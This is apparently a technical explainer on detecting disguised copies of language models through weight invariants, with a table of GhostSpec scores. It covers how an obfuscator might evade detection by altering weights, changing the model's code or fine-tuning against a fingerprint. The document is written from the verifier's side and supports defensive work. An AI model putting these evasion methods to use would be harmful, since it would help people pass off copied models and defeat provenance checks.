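$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & -100 \\ -100 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting a nearly singular matrix can magnify rounding errors. Suppose such a matrix transforms $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$. If rounding changes the result to $(1.004, 1)$, the inverse can give $(1.4, -0.4)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The obfuscator therefore has to avoid these matrices. The changes that RoPE permits within a pair don't have this problem, because a rotation times a scale never magnifies relative errors.

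### When the model's code changes too

An obfuscator who can change the code that runs the model can make some weight changes that the architecture otherwise rules out, by adding a step that undoes the change where no existing weight matrix can. Chen and colleagues, for example, transform keys after RoPE, which requires an extra computation for every new query and key. Transforming them before RoPE would be worse because the correction would then depend on each stored key's position.

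Such steps leave evidence outside the standard weight matrices. The code has an extra operation, the weight file has an extra matrix, or the configuration has a different setting, such as RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm or separate input and output embeddings. A verifier should first read the code and configuration, then multiply any extra linear steps back into the neighbouring weights where possible before computing invariants. Quantisation methods add the same kinds of steps to save memory, so unusual code isn't proof of copying.

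### Further training

Invariants determine what the model computes, so training that changes the model's behaviour also changes the invariants. Inverting GhostSpec's formula gives the size of this change. The table compares several models with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | GhostSpec score | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised copy | 0.9761 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned | 0.9760 | less than 0.00001 |
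| Llemma 7B, much longer training | 0.9532 | 0.0007 |
| OPT 6.7B, unrelated | 0.5025 | 0.0037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated | 0.0000 | more than 0.013 |

The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a difference of 0.0020. Llemma, which Zhu and colleagues say had 750 billion tokens of further training, shows about a third of that difference.

Further training can change the invariants more than it changes the coordinates of the weights. Zhang and Goldstein explain that the loss doesn't change along a symmetry, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and training doesn't tend to rotate the residual stream or shuffle the neurons. This argument assumes exact arithmetic and an optimiser that treats all directions alike. Adam doesn't, but their tests still worked on models that Adam had trained for trillions of additional tokens. If an obfuscator disguises a model and then trains it further, the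 verifier's best approach is probably to estimate the disguise, undo it and compare the weights directly.

An obfuscator can also train the model to evade a fingerprint. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with a loss that rewarded distance from the original singular values, and found it difficult to change these values much without hurting performance. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one method of attack.

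Training a new model from random weights on another model's outputs leaves none of these traces, so a verifier has to detect this kind of copying by comparing the models' behaviour instead of their weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent of its teacher.
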